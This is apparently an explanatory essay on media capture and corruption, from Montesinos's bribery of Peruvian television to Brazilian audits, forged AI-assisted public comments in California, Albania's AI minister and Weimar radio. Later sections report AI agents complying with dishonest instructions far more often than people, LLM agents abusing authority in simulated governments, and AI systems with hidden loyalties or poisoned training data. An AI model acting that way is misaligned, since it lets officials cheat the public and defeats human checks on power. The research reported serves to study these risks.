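Channel 2's contract ran from November 1999 to April 9, 2000, the day of the first round of the presidential election. It let Montesinos review the headlines every day before broadcast and barred the channel from interviewing a candidate without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day. No court would have enforced the contract, so Montesinos paid monthly, which meant an owner who broke the deal would lose the next instalment. He also had staff transcribe broadcasts around the clock and measure the time given to each side.

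Newspapers were cheaper to bribe. *El Tío*, a tabloid, charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article. The government also rewarded friendly media with advertising. It increased its advertising spending by 52% between 1997 and 1999, becoming the country's largest advertiser. It also let media companies pay off tax debts by running its advertisements.

Researchers now call this media capture, in which a government or its allies control what the media report without having to own or formally censor them. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) credits the media researcher Anya Schiffrin with drawing attention to the role of private business. Peru's law still protected a free press, but it could not stop owners from selling control of their news programmes.

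When bribery failed, the government used its legal powers. In 1997 Channel 2, whose majority owner was Baruch Ivcher, reported that the secret police had tortured its own agents and that Montesinos's income was far above his salary. Ivcher was a naturalised Peruvian born in Israel, and the Interior Ministry took away his citizenship. Because foreigners could not own a television channel, a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. Ivcher later told a reporter that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. The government used a rule against foreign ownership, which sounds like a reasonable defence against foreign propaganda, to silence reports of its own corruption.

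### Was television really the strongest check?

Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel roughly 100 times what he paid a typical politician or judge. McMillan and Zoido argue that he therefore presumably considered television the greatest danger. Their argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people pay for something is evidence of how much they want it.

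The television channels' owners were also much richer than the politicians and judges. An extra $10,000 a month could more than double a congressman's income, but would hardly have interested a channel owner. McMillan and Zoido don't think wealth is the whole explanation, partly because the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe.

A bigger problem is that a price also depends on whether the buyer can go to someone else. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority and had 69 other members to choose from. Montesinos persuaded twelve to change parties and paid five more to stay where they were and inform on their colleagues. If one of them had demanded a million dollars, he could have asked another. Because he had two more defectors than he needed, no single defector could end the majority by leaving.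 But if Channel 4 had refused his money, buying another channel would not have kept Channel 4 quiet.

Suppose that a majority in Congress and silence on Channel 4 were each worth $5 million a month to Montesinos. He could get the majority by paying twelve members $20,000 each, or $240,000 in total, while Channel 4's owner could hold out for much of the $5 million. The amount he paid for each check is therefore only a minimum for what he thought it was worth. McMillan and Zoido accept that bargaining power explains part of the difference in price, but the prices alone don't show how much.

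Judges were also cheap to bribe because, by 1997, 73% of them had only provisional posts and the government could dismiss them. Their low price may therefore show that Fujimori had already weakened the courts, not that independent courts would have been a weak check. Montesinos also had less reason to bargain hard than someone spending their own money, because he was spending public money and had plenty of it. His bookkeeper said that $8 million to $9 million a month was coming in by 2000.

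Montesinos's behaviour is better evidence of how much television mattered to him than the size of his bribes. He met television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. At a meeting in 1999, one of his generals said, "If we do not control the television we do not do anything." The serious newspapers worried Montesinos much less. He dismissed *El Comercio*, which printed 80,000 copies, but said he was worried about Channel 4, which had two million viewers.

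McMillan and Zoido explain this fear by arguing that citizens are the final check on a government, but can remove it only if enough of them act together. A person who would join a protest of 100,000 people may sensibly stay away from a protest of ten. She needs to know what the government has done, that many others know it too, and that they expect her to know it. Economists call this common knowledge. A broadcast that nearly everyone sees can create it more easily than a newspaper that only the educated read.

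They also put the argument in symbols. Let V(M, J) be the value to Montesinos of controlling the media and the judiciary, where M and J are each 1 if he controls them and 0 if he does not. They propose:

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

By this reasoning, controlling the media is valuable by itself and more valuable with control of the courts, but controlling the courts without the media is worth nothing. The last claim seems too strong, because a compliant judge gave Montesinos control of Channel 2 when he could not buy it, and judges on the elections board let Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitution's limit. Montesinos may have needed the judges even though they were cheap to bribe.

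### One channel he had not bought

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the grabbing hand*, give a more general reason why one independent outlet matters. In their model, a government pays media outlets to keep quiet about bad news. Each outlet it silences makes the story more valuable to those still free to publish it, and the last one left would have an exclusive. So the government must offer every outlet as much as it could earn by being the only one to break the story. If an exclusive is worth $1 million, silencing five outlets costs $5 million. Having many independent outlets should therefore make the media harder to capture.

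The remaining outlet was Channel N, a cable news channel owned by the newspaper *El Comercio*. Most Peruvians could not afford the subscription, and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. Montesinos may have thought it too small to bother with. He may also have known that the owners would refuse a bribe, since their newspaper was financially healthy and they valued its reputation.

On September 14, 2000, Fernando Olivera, an opposition congressman, played a videotape to reporters in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Nobody has established how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and warned them they would fall with him, but Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. The other channels then began showing it too, perhaps because so many people had already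 heard about it. Kouri said on television that the money was a personal loan, which probably made more people curious.

Fujimori resigned from a hotel in Tokyo on November 19. According to *The Permanent Coup* (2019), his prime minister, Federico Salas, called a press conference that Sunday morning to announce the resignation to Peruvians. Salas later confessed that Montesinos had been paying him $30,000 a month.

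The tape set off the crisis, but other factors also contributed to Fujimori's fall. Independent newspapers had reported abuses for years without bringing him down, but by September 2000 he was weaker. Many people thought he had rigged the May election, and the opposition had organised large protests. The same tape might have done much less damage in 1995, when he was popular and the economy was growing. Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila (2019), in *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, argue that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to the change of government. In Congress, for example, Fujimori had bought a majority with only two seats to spare, and the opposition took control a few days before he resigned. If he had abolished Congress for good, his opponents would have had no majority to win back.

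### Does exposure work elsewhere?

Three months after the government fell, the Los Angeles Times' *After Fraud, Bribes, Videotapes, Peru Finds Hope in Disclosure* described Peru as fearful but hopeful about disclosure. McMillan and Zoido were also hopeful, and suggested offering whistleblowers cash and immunity from prosecution. One government's fall cannot show how well exposure works in general, but a lottery in Brazil gave researchers a better test.

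In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how randomly chosen municipalities had spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors visited each town for about ten days, and the government then published their findings. In one town, the auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The builder had given the mayor's family an apartment.

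Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared towns audited before the 2004 local elections with towns audited afterwards. Because a lottery decided the timing, the two groups should have been alike except that voters in the first could know the results. Among the 373 mayors who could run for a second term, an audit before the election reduced the chance of re-election by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so there may have been no average effect.

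This average could hide opposite effects, because voters already expected some corruption, so a clean report might help a mayor while a bad one might hurt. In Ferraz and Finan's preferred analysis, an early audit that reported two violations lowered the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and one that reported three lowered it by almost 14. That analysis leaves out eleven towns with more than five violations. Including them in the same simple model gives a smaller effect that could be due to chance, although a more flexible model still shows a clear one. The evidence that voters punished corruption is therefore reasonable, but less firm than the headline figures suggest.

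Local radio seems to have mattered a great deal. In towns with one AM station, an early audit that reported three violations reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 points, compared with about 4 points in towns without a station. If the auditors found no corruption, the audit raised the mayor's chance by 17 points in towns with a station. But the lottery did not decide which towns had radio. Ferraz and Finan found that differences in income, education and population did not explain the result, though other differences might. According to EGAP's *Electoral Responses to Corruption Revelations*, only 27% of the towns had an AM station. That is about 100 towns, which is not many for comparing early and late audits at several levels of corruption.

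Later trials were much less encouraging. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the first project of Metaketa, an initiative in which separate teams run similar experiments and agree in advance how to combine the results. Six teams completed trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. Within two months of an election, they gave randomly chosen voters information about how their politicians had performed, by leaflet, text message or video. The combined analysis covers 24,007 observations.

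Bad news about a politician raised support for that politician by 0.4 points, and good news changed it by 0.6 points. Neither result is distinguishable from zero, with margins of error of about 3 points either way. The information had no clear effect on turnout either. The researchers ran 18,886 versions of the analysis to see whether their choices of method had produced these results, and bad news had a statistically significant effect on vote choice in only 0.6% of them. On average, the information also failed to change what people thought of their politicians' honesty and effort, an early step between seeing the information and changing a vote.

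The Brazilian audits and the Metaketa trials contradict each other less than they seem to, because neither showed a clear effect on average and they measured different things. Ferraz and Finan's main figures are chances of winning, which a small change in votes can greatly alter in a close race. Among mayors who ran again, early audits reduced the change in vote share since the last election by only 3.2 points, which is close to the smallest effect the Metaketa trials could detect.

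Another difference is that the Metaketa teams mostly gave the information to individuals in private, while in Brazil rival candidates could use the audits in their campaigns. In the small town of Viçosa, a challenger showed the auditors' findings on a large screen in the centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes. A voter who gets a private text message does not know whether her neighbours have seen it, but someone who hears the news on local radio can assume that they have heard it too. McMillan and Zoido make the same argument about television. Three of the Metaketa teams tested it by also giving out information in public. They found a large effect for good news, mostly because of one trial, and none for bad news, so their results are at best weak support for the idea that public exposure hurts corrupt politicians.

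Exposure can also work without voters. No election took place between the broadcast of Kouri's tape and Fujimori's resignation, so the tape must have worked through protesters, members of Congress and frightened allies. In Brazil, the audits also went to prosecutors. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, from the Brazilian research and teaching institute IDP, summarises a larger study by Avis, Ferraz and Finan of 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. They found that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, and they attributed most of the reduction to deterrents outside elections, such as the risk of prosecution. Disclosure may therefore depend as much on independent prosecutors as on well-informed voters, and Montesinos made sure that Peru had neither.

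### What AI might change

No study has measured how AI affects the price of bribing a press or a parliament. There are plausible arguments that it has an effect, but some of them conflict on whether AI raises or lowers the price.

Montesinos had to control a handful of television channels. A government today faces thousands of websites, podcasts and social media accounts, and AI makes it cheaper to start new ones. By Besley and Prat's reasoning, this should make capture much more expensive, but only if the outlets are independent of each other and able to reach the public with an exclusive. *The Architecture of Media Capture* notes that captured systems can keep dozens or even hundreds of outlets while eliminating journalism that seriously challenges those in power. If one person owns a hundred websites, a government can capture them all with one bribe. Even an honest website may reach so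 few people that a scandal it reveals never becomes common knowledge. Channel N was small too, but the big channels, which almost everyone watched, followed it.

AI could also return control of the news to a few gatekeepers. If most people got their news from a few chatbots, a government could pressure the companies behind them much as Montesinos pressured the television owners. That is still some way off, at least for elections, since only a small minority of Americans used chatbots for information about the 2026 vote.

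A government might instead create fake news outlets rather than bribe real ones. A chatbot can write, for almost nothing, the kind of headline for which *El Tío* charged $3,000. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* reports that NewsGuard had counted 3,006 unreliable AI-generated news sites in 16 languages by March 2026. NewsGuard also counts more than 1,600 partisan sites that pose as local American newspapers, while 1,213 real dailies are still operating. According to the Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, the research company Insikt Group found in 2024 that Russian groups were using AI to copy articles from established outlets and add Russian narratives.

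But these are counts of websites, not readers, and headlines were only a small part of what Montesinos bought. Five of the ten duties in Channel 2's contract barred it from broadcasting certain things. He was paying mainly for the silence of people who already had an audience, which a fake news site cannot provide. It can help insult and discredit independent journalists, as his tabloids did. It could also help a politician benefit from the liar's dividend. Kouri had to say that the cash on the tape was a loan, but a politician in his position now could call the video a fake and have such sites repeat the claim.

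The most worrying argument is that AI could remove the need for accomplices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make this argument in the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. They worry about AI systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties hidden from their users, and a small group having sole access to much better AI than everyone else.

Accomplices are also a risk to a corrupt leader because any of them may talk. More than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges over their part in Montesinos's network. Suppose that each of 1,400 accomplices has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking serious evidence in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is:

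1 − 0.999^1400 = 75%

With 50 accomplices, the chance of keeping the secret falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, and in a real network one leak makes others more likely. But they show how a leader who replaced most of his accomplices with software could keep a secret for much longer, even if the remaining people were no more loyal.

AI could not easily replace all of Montesinos's accomplices. It could have done the work of the staff who transcribed the news, and perhaps of the bookkeeper. But it could not have cast a congressman's vote or signed a judge's ruling, because the law gives those powers to particular people, and it could not have taken over Channel 4's audience. A leader who wants to keep the appearance of democracy would still have to buy or frighten legislators, judges and broadcasters. The danger is greater if he stops caring about appearances. Fujimori needed the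 army's cooperation when he closed Congress in 1992. A president with automated forces that obeyed only him might not need that cooperation, and he would then have less reason to bribe Congress because he could close it.

An AI system has no use for a cash bribe, which is one reason to consider using AI in public procurement. But it has no career or family to protect, and no conscience unless its developers give it something similar. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend building AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no single person controls the most capable ones. Records of what officials ask these systems to do could also serve as evidence, as Montesinos's tapes did, if someone outside the leader's control can obtain those records.

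## California and Albania: AI inside government decisions

Officials base many decisions on material that others send them, such as residents' letters or companies' bids. Someone who controls that material can influence a decision without bribing the officials. In California, regulators received thousands of emails against a clean-air proposal, which a consultant had sent through a platform that advertises its AI. In Albania, the prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister and promised that it would clean up corruption in public contracts.

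### Twenty thousand emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each new gas appliance and faced sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising to 90% by 2036. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths, but the board rejected them 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

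Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while an item on the board's agenda usually attracts a handful. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Government Technology's reprint of the investigation, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that a public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had taken credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. Nine months after the vote, the public still did not know who had funded the emails, whereas super PACs in the midterms had to disclose their donors.

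Whether this was astroturfing depends largely on whether the people named in the emails had agreed to send them. Companies can legitimately help people write to a regulator about opinions they already hold. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said his company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If 500,000 people produced 20,000 emails, about 4% responded, which is plausible for people who have joined such campaigns before. The volume alone therefore does not prove forgery.

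It is also uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that Clevinger has denied using it in this campaign but confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The district never definitively concluded that the comments were AI-generated, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. A forger can send letters in other people's names without AI, using only a list of names. AI would mainly help by making each letter different, since staff can easily recognise and discount 20,000 copies of the same one.

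### Five replies

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent or authorised them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

These replies do not show that 60% of the emails were fake. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably was not random, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name may be more likely to reply than someone who vaguely remembers signing a letter. But a forged email may also list an address that nobody reads, in which case the victim would never reply. Among the 172 people, the number who had not agreed to write could be anywhere from 3 to 170.

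The replies do at least indicate that somebody sent the regulator emails in the names of residents who had not agreed to it, unless all three people forgot what they had signed. Staff found other oddities, such as an email thanking the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, but a platform that sends letters for its users might do the same with genuine ones.

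At the same reply rate, the district would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies. That would narrow the margin of error to about 10 points either way, but the people who replied might still differ from those who didn't. Choosing 200 names at random and phoning them until most had answered would give a much better estimate.

Evidence of forged comments has also emerged elsewhere. The San Francisco Chronicle identified ten people who denied sending emails to Bay Area air regulators, where a business-backed group had used a platform called Speak4. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigned for the Los Angeles rules, includes this case in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Takemura reports that two county commissioners in North Carolina answered CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed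 senders had not written them. These denials make it more likely that forgery is a recurring problem, but they don't show what share of the comments were forged.

### Did the emails decide the vote?

If one majority member had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and two could have reversed it. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink had said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference". After reporters started asking about the emails, he described them as part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules. As a consultant, he had reason to exaggerate the campaign's effect when advertising it and to play it down when its methods were questioned, so his statements are weak evidence either way.

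Board members had other reasons to vote no. The top federal prosecutor in the area, a Trump appointee, had warned that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many of the opponents worried about costs. The gas company and its allies had also been urging mayors to object, partly with misleading information, according to Takemura. Some board members are local politicians, who may care more about a mayor's letter than a stranger's email.

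The emails could have changed the result, but nobody has shown that they did. Messages that undecided members sent to colleagues before and after the emails arrived would be better evidence, and an investigator could ask for them. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaigns in Los Angeles and the Bay Area. That spring, Takemura reported that nobody had yet opened a formal investigation.

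Even 20,000 genuine emails would have been a poor guide to public opinion, because they would represent about one resident in 850 and the campaign chose whom to ask. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would tell the board far more about what people want. Public comments are more useful for raising facts and objections that the staff have missed. For that purpose, a good argument should count once, no matter how many people send it.

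A California bill, SB 1159, would allow public agencies to ignore comments generated by AI. Under the bill, an AI system would not count as a "member of the public" in the laws on open meetings and public records. State senator Christopher Cabaldon, who introduced the bill in February 2026, argues that the effort of writing to a government shows how much somebody cares, and that AI can reduce this effort to zero. The bill was still pending when Planning Magazine covered it in June. It would not settle the Los Angeles dispute, which is mainly about the use of real people's names, because the district would still have to find out which emails those people had approved.

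Agencies could ask for more proof of identity, but every extra step also discourages honest people. One adviser on public engagement suggests asking only for a ZIP code, which protects privacy but would hardly stop a company with its own database of residents. Emailing each person a confirmation link might be a reasonable compromise, though a forger could supply addresses he controls.

### Albania's AI minister

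Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption first. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system that had started in January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Rama argued that Diella could make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption" (Euronews, 2025).

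The title had little legal substance. Kayser-Bril points out in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a decree of September 19 made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. If Diella ever awarded a contract unfairly, Albanians would have to hold Rama to account.

In practice, Diella helped people apply for documents and book appointments online, according to Jakes's January 2026 New York Times article, *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. Albanians used to pay bribes for these services, so putting them online was an improvement, though probably more because of the website than the chatbot. Jakes wrote that Diella would soon be able to summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still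 described work on tenders as something Diella would do eventually, and said the government had not fully explained how.

Jakes reports that analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations had nevertheless credited Diella, the AI minister, in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This seems doubtful, since Diella still could not summarise bids a month later. Jakes also notes that nobody can measure how much corruption it has prevented.

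There is still a decent argument for using AI this way. Rama told Jakes that fair dealing is difficult in a country where everyone is related. Software has no family ties, and if it applied published criteria the same way to every bid, officials would have less room to favour their friends.

### The case against the agency's leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they had placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. They suspect both of belonging to a criminal group led by two businessmen. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), the prosecutors allege that the group used intimidation and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals, so that companies chosen in advance would win contracts.

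The investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group inflated tender values and chose the winners. They also suspect that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that someone kidnapped an entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop his appeals.

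These are still accusations. In mid-August 2026 IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted anyone. French police had arrested one of the alleged leaders in July, and Albanian police arrested the other on August 26. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had requested. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

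### How an honest system can choose a rigged winner

If the allegations are true, Diella might not have prevented the fraud even by judging the bids impartially, because much of the fraud took place before anyone compared them. Suppose AKSHI wants to buy servers worth €3 million and a corrupt official sets the price ceiling at €5 million. An honest company bids €3.2 million but withdraws after a threat. The favoured company bids €4.6 million, and a friendly company submits a sham bid of €4.9 million. Diella correctly picks the lower of the two remaining bids, and the public overpays by €1.6 million.

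Officials can get the same result by writing the criteria to fit one company. Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026) reports that an official told prosecutors somebody had fixed all the tender criteria beforehand. The finished documents reached his working group from an email address that concealed who had prepared them. An AI system that applied those criteria consistently would favour the intended winner every time, and the result would look fairer than it was because the system has no relatives to benefit.

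The Los Angeles regulator had a similar problem, because its safeguard also relied on people to supply honest inputs. Software could have counted the 20,000 emails correctly, but the total would still have been a poor measure of public opinion if a campaign had invented some of the support.

Whoever operates an AI system can also corrupt it directly. Kayser-Bril argues that an AI system that outsiders cannot audit would make tenders safer to rig, because someone could alter the code or poison the training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. Albania's government says Diella's work can be audited. An audit would be much less reassuring if AKSHI chose the auditors or could edit the records beforehand.

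The investigation into AKSHI came from prosecutors in a special unit that Albania created in 2019. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told Jakes that the government had not interfered with the investigation, and he saw the exposure of the case as a sign that Albania accepts it has a problem. This counts in the government's favour, but it supports the case for independent prosecutors and is little evidence of an AI minister's value.

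### People cheat more when AI does it for them

An official who wants a particular result may also find it easier to cheat through AI than in person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nature, 2025). In the basic task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could make money by lying.

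When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to let a machine report for them. About 75% of those who gave it explicit rules, such as what to report for each roll, were honest, compared with 12% to 16% of those who only set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. This is probably because people feel less guilty about asking for profit than about writing a rule to report a two as a six.

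Some of these participants may not have seen choosing profit as an instruction to lie, and cheating an experimenter out of small sums is very different from stealing from a government. But vague goals are common in procurement. An official could tell an AI system to favour "reliable suppliers with relevant experience" without having to name the company he wants to win.

Köbis and colleagues also compared how human and AI agents responded to written instructions. In the die-roll task, 42% of people fully complied with openly dishonest instructions, compared with 93% of the AI agents. In a tax-evasion task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models are now old, so the rates may be out of date. The difference still matters for corruption, because an employee who refuses to falsify a record is a small check on the boss.

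The most effective protection they tested was an instruction that explicitly banned cheating in the task at hand. It reduced compliance with requests to cheat but usually did not eliminate it. Somebody also has to add the instruction, and a corrupt official who controls the system's instructions would leave it out.

### Corruption among AI agents

AI agents might also break rules without anyone asking them to. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) simulated governments in which each agent represented an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own goals and powers. A program passed messages between the agents and worked out the results of their actions. A separate language model then searched the transcripts for abuses.

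The researchers used three templates, which they called communist, socialist and federal. The templates differed in how far they concentrated power and who oversaw it, and the socialist one spread authority most widely. The table gives, for four of the six models, the percentage of runs with at least one clear case of "core corruption", such as an abuse of authority or an exchange of favours.

| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | Federal template |
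| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru warn against reading these rates as facts about real regimes. The templates are simplified scenarios. One bad passage is also enough to count a whole run as corrupt, so longer transcripts have more chances to fail.

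They conclude that, except for models that nearly always fail, the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model. Their numbers give this only limited support. Under the communist template, switching from Claude to GPT-5 mini raises the rate by 65 points, more than any change of template does for either model. The two models also do worst under different templates. Judging by the percentages, each combination was probably run only about ten times, so chance could explain some of these differences, and could easily explain even the gap between 75% and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

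The same model can behave quite differently under different rules. Claude had no core corruption under one template and plenty under another, so a good result in one setting does not show that a model is safe in general. S P and Kumaraguru recommend testing AI agents under realistic rules before giving them authority, keeping records that outsiders can audit, and having people review important actions. Whether or not a court convicts its former leaders, AKSHI would be a poor choice to run such tests for Diella or to keep the records, because it would be checking its own work.

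Brazil has a more promising arrangement. Its federal comptroller's office, which also ran the lottery audits, uses a tool called Alice to find suspicious tenders. A tool like this can compare many contracts and detect patterns, such as the same companies repeatedly losing to the same winner or winning bids always falling just under the price ceiling. Diella would miss them if it assessed one tender at a time. But no software can detect a threat made in person, so honest bidders would still need prosecutors to protect them if they complained.

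## Radio in Weimar Germany and Rwanda

Diella could end up serving whoever ran the agency behind it, and a state broadcaster could likewise end up serving whoever controlled it. Researchers can measure some of radio's effects by comparing places that had good reception with places where distance or hills left almost none. In Germany before 1933, the state controlled radio and mostly kept the Nazis off it. In Rwanda in 1994, a nominally private station called for the killing of an ethnic minority, and the United States declined to jam it.

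### German radio changes hands

German broadcasting began in Berlin in October 1923. Regional companies made the programmes, partly with private money, but the post office controlled the network. The Interior Ministry controlled the agency that wrote the news bulletins, and each station had a supervisory committee that could block political material. Under guidelines from 1926, radio was supposed to serve no party, but ministers could explain their policies on air while Nazis and Communists rarely got to speak.

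Around the end of the 1920s the government began to broadcast more political news, slanted in its own favour. It tightened its control in 1932 under Franz von Papen, a conservative chancellor who had very little support in parliament and relied on presidential decrees. Papen gave his government a regular slot on every station. His ministers also drew up a reform that removed the remaining private shareholders and put national commissioners in charge. But he let parties other than the Communists give talks before the July election, which put Nazi politicians on the air. Papen wanted a more authoritarian state and hoped to use the Nazis to get it, so his radio policy is a poor example of a democracy defending itself.

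Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, and spoke to the nation by radio two days later, without having to seize a station or pass a broadcasting law. Until the March 5 election, the stations carried his speeches and kept the opposition off the air.

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used this change of control to study how radio affected voting. They estimated signal strength across the country and used local subscription figures to check that places with a stronger signal had more listeners. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed between elections in places with good and poor reception. They compared changes rather than vote shares because reception was better near big cities, where the Nazis tended to do worse anyway.

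Once the government introduced its political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. During the 1933 campaign, radio helped the Nazis instead. This reversal is the most convincing part of the study. If places with good reception had resisted the Nazis for some other reason, such as better newspapers, it is hard to see why that resistance would have weakened within five weeks of Hitler's appointment.

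State radio slowed the Nazis' rise but did not come close to stopping it. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6% in May 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. It fell to 33.1% that November, then rose to 43.9% in March 1933.

Radio probably explains only part of that last jump of 10.8 points. Germany had about 4.3 million licensed sets, roughly one for every four households. If the broadcasts won over one in ten voters in those households, they added:

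0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and people also listened at neighbours' homes and to loudspeakers in public squares, so the true effect could have been larger. But the Nazis were also arresting Communists, closing newspapers and using their stormtroopers as auxiliary police.

Under the Nazi dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that radio's effect depended on what listeners already believed. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and had the opposite effect where that history was weak.

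### Did the republic ban too little or too much?

The Weimar Republic also restricted what the Nazis could print and say. After nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, parliament passed the Law for the Protection of the Republic. It allowed the authorities to ban a daily newspaper for up to four weeks and other periodicals for up to six months. Emergency decrees in 1931 extended these powers. Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925, and Prussia and several other states did the same. Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927 and Prussia in 1928.

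Loewenstein and others who think the republic did too little or acted too late can point to weak enforcement. Hitler led an armed uprising in Munich in 1923, and a court sentenced him to five years for treason, but he was free before the end of 1924. The judges also refused to deport him, although he was an Austrian citizen and the 1922 law provided for deportation. The government did not outlaw the SA, the Nazis' stormtroopers, until April 1932. Papen lifted the ban two months later, and scores of people died in street fighting before the July election.

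This is good evidence that the courts and Papen were far too lenient. But most of it concerns treason and a private army, which a government can suppress without restricting anyone's opinions. It does not show that longer newspaper bans would have kept the Nazis out of power.

By contrast, Jacob Mchangama, a Danish lawyer and historian of free speech, calls the belief that tougher censorship could have stopped Hitler the "Weimar fallacy" in *Free Speech* (2022). He argues that the bans gave the Nazis publicity. On a 1920s poster showing Hitler with his mouth taped shut, the Nazis complained that he alone, of two billion people on earth, could not speak in Germany. The authorities repeatedly took Julius Streicher, publisher of the anti-Semitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, to court, and he presented himself as a martyr.

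The poster shows that the Nazis tried to exploit the bans, but not whether the bans gained them votes. The party won just 2.6% of the vote in May 1928, when Prussia's speaking ban was still in force, and its great rise came after the ban had ended. The Depression began in between and put millions of people out of work, so the timing alone cannot show whether the end of the ban, the Depression or both caused the rise.

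Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, offer better evidence on the speeches themselves. They used data on 455 of Hitler's public appearances from 1927 to 1933 to compare election results in places where he spoke with results in similar places where he did not. They found that the speeches had little effect on the vote. If so, a longer speaking ban would have lost him few votes, at least directly, and both sides of the dispute probably overstate the ban's importance.

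Mchangama's other claim, that the republic gave its successors legal tools, is easier to document. Weimar's presidents had often used Article 48 of the constitution, which let them rule by decree in an emergency. On February 4, 1933, Hitler's government used the same article to widen its power to ban newspapers and meetings. On February 28, the day after a fire in the parliament building, another decree suspended freedom of speech and the press.

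Hitler soon wrote his own laws, so what he inherited mainly saved him time in the last few weeks when opponents could still campaign against him. In February 1933 he still had only two other Nazis in his cabinet, an election to win, and a police force and civil service he had not yet purged. Officials who had spent years enforcing newspaper bans under emergency decrees did not have to decide whether to obey something new.

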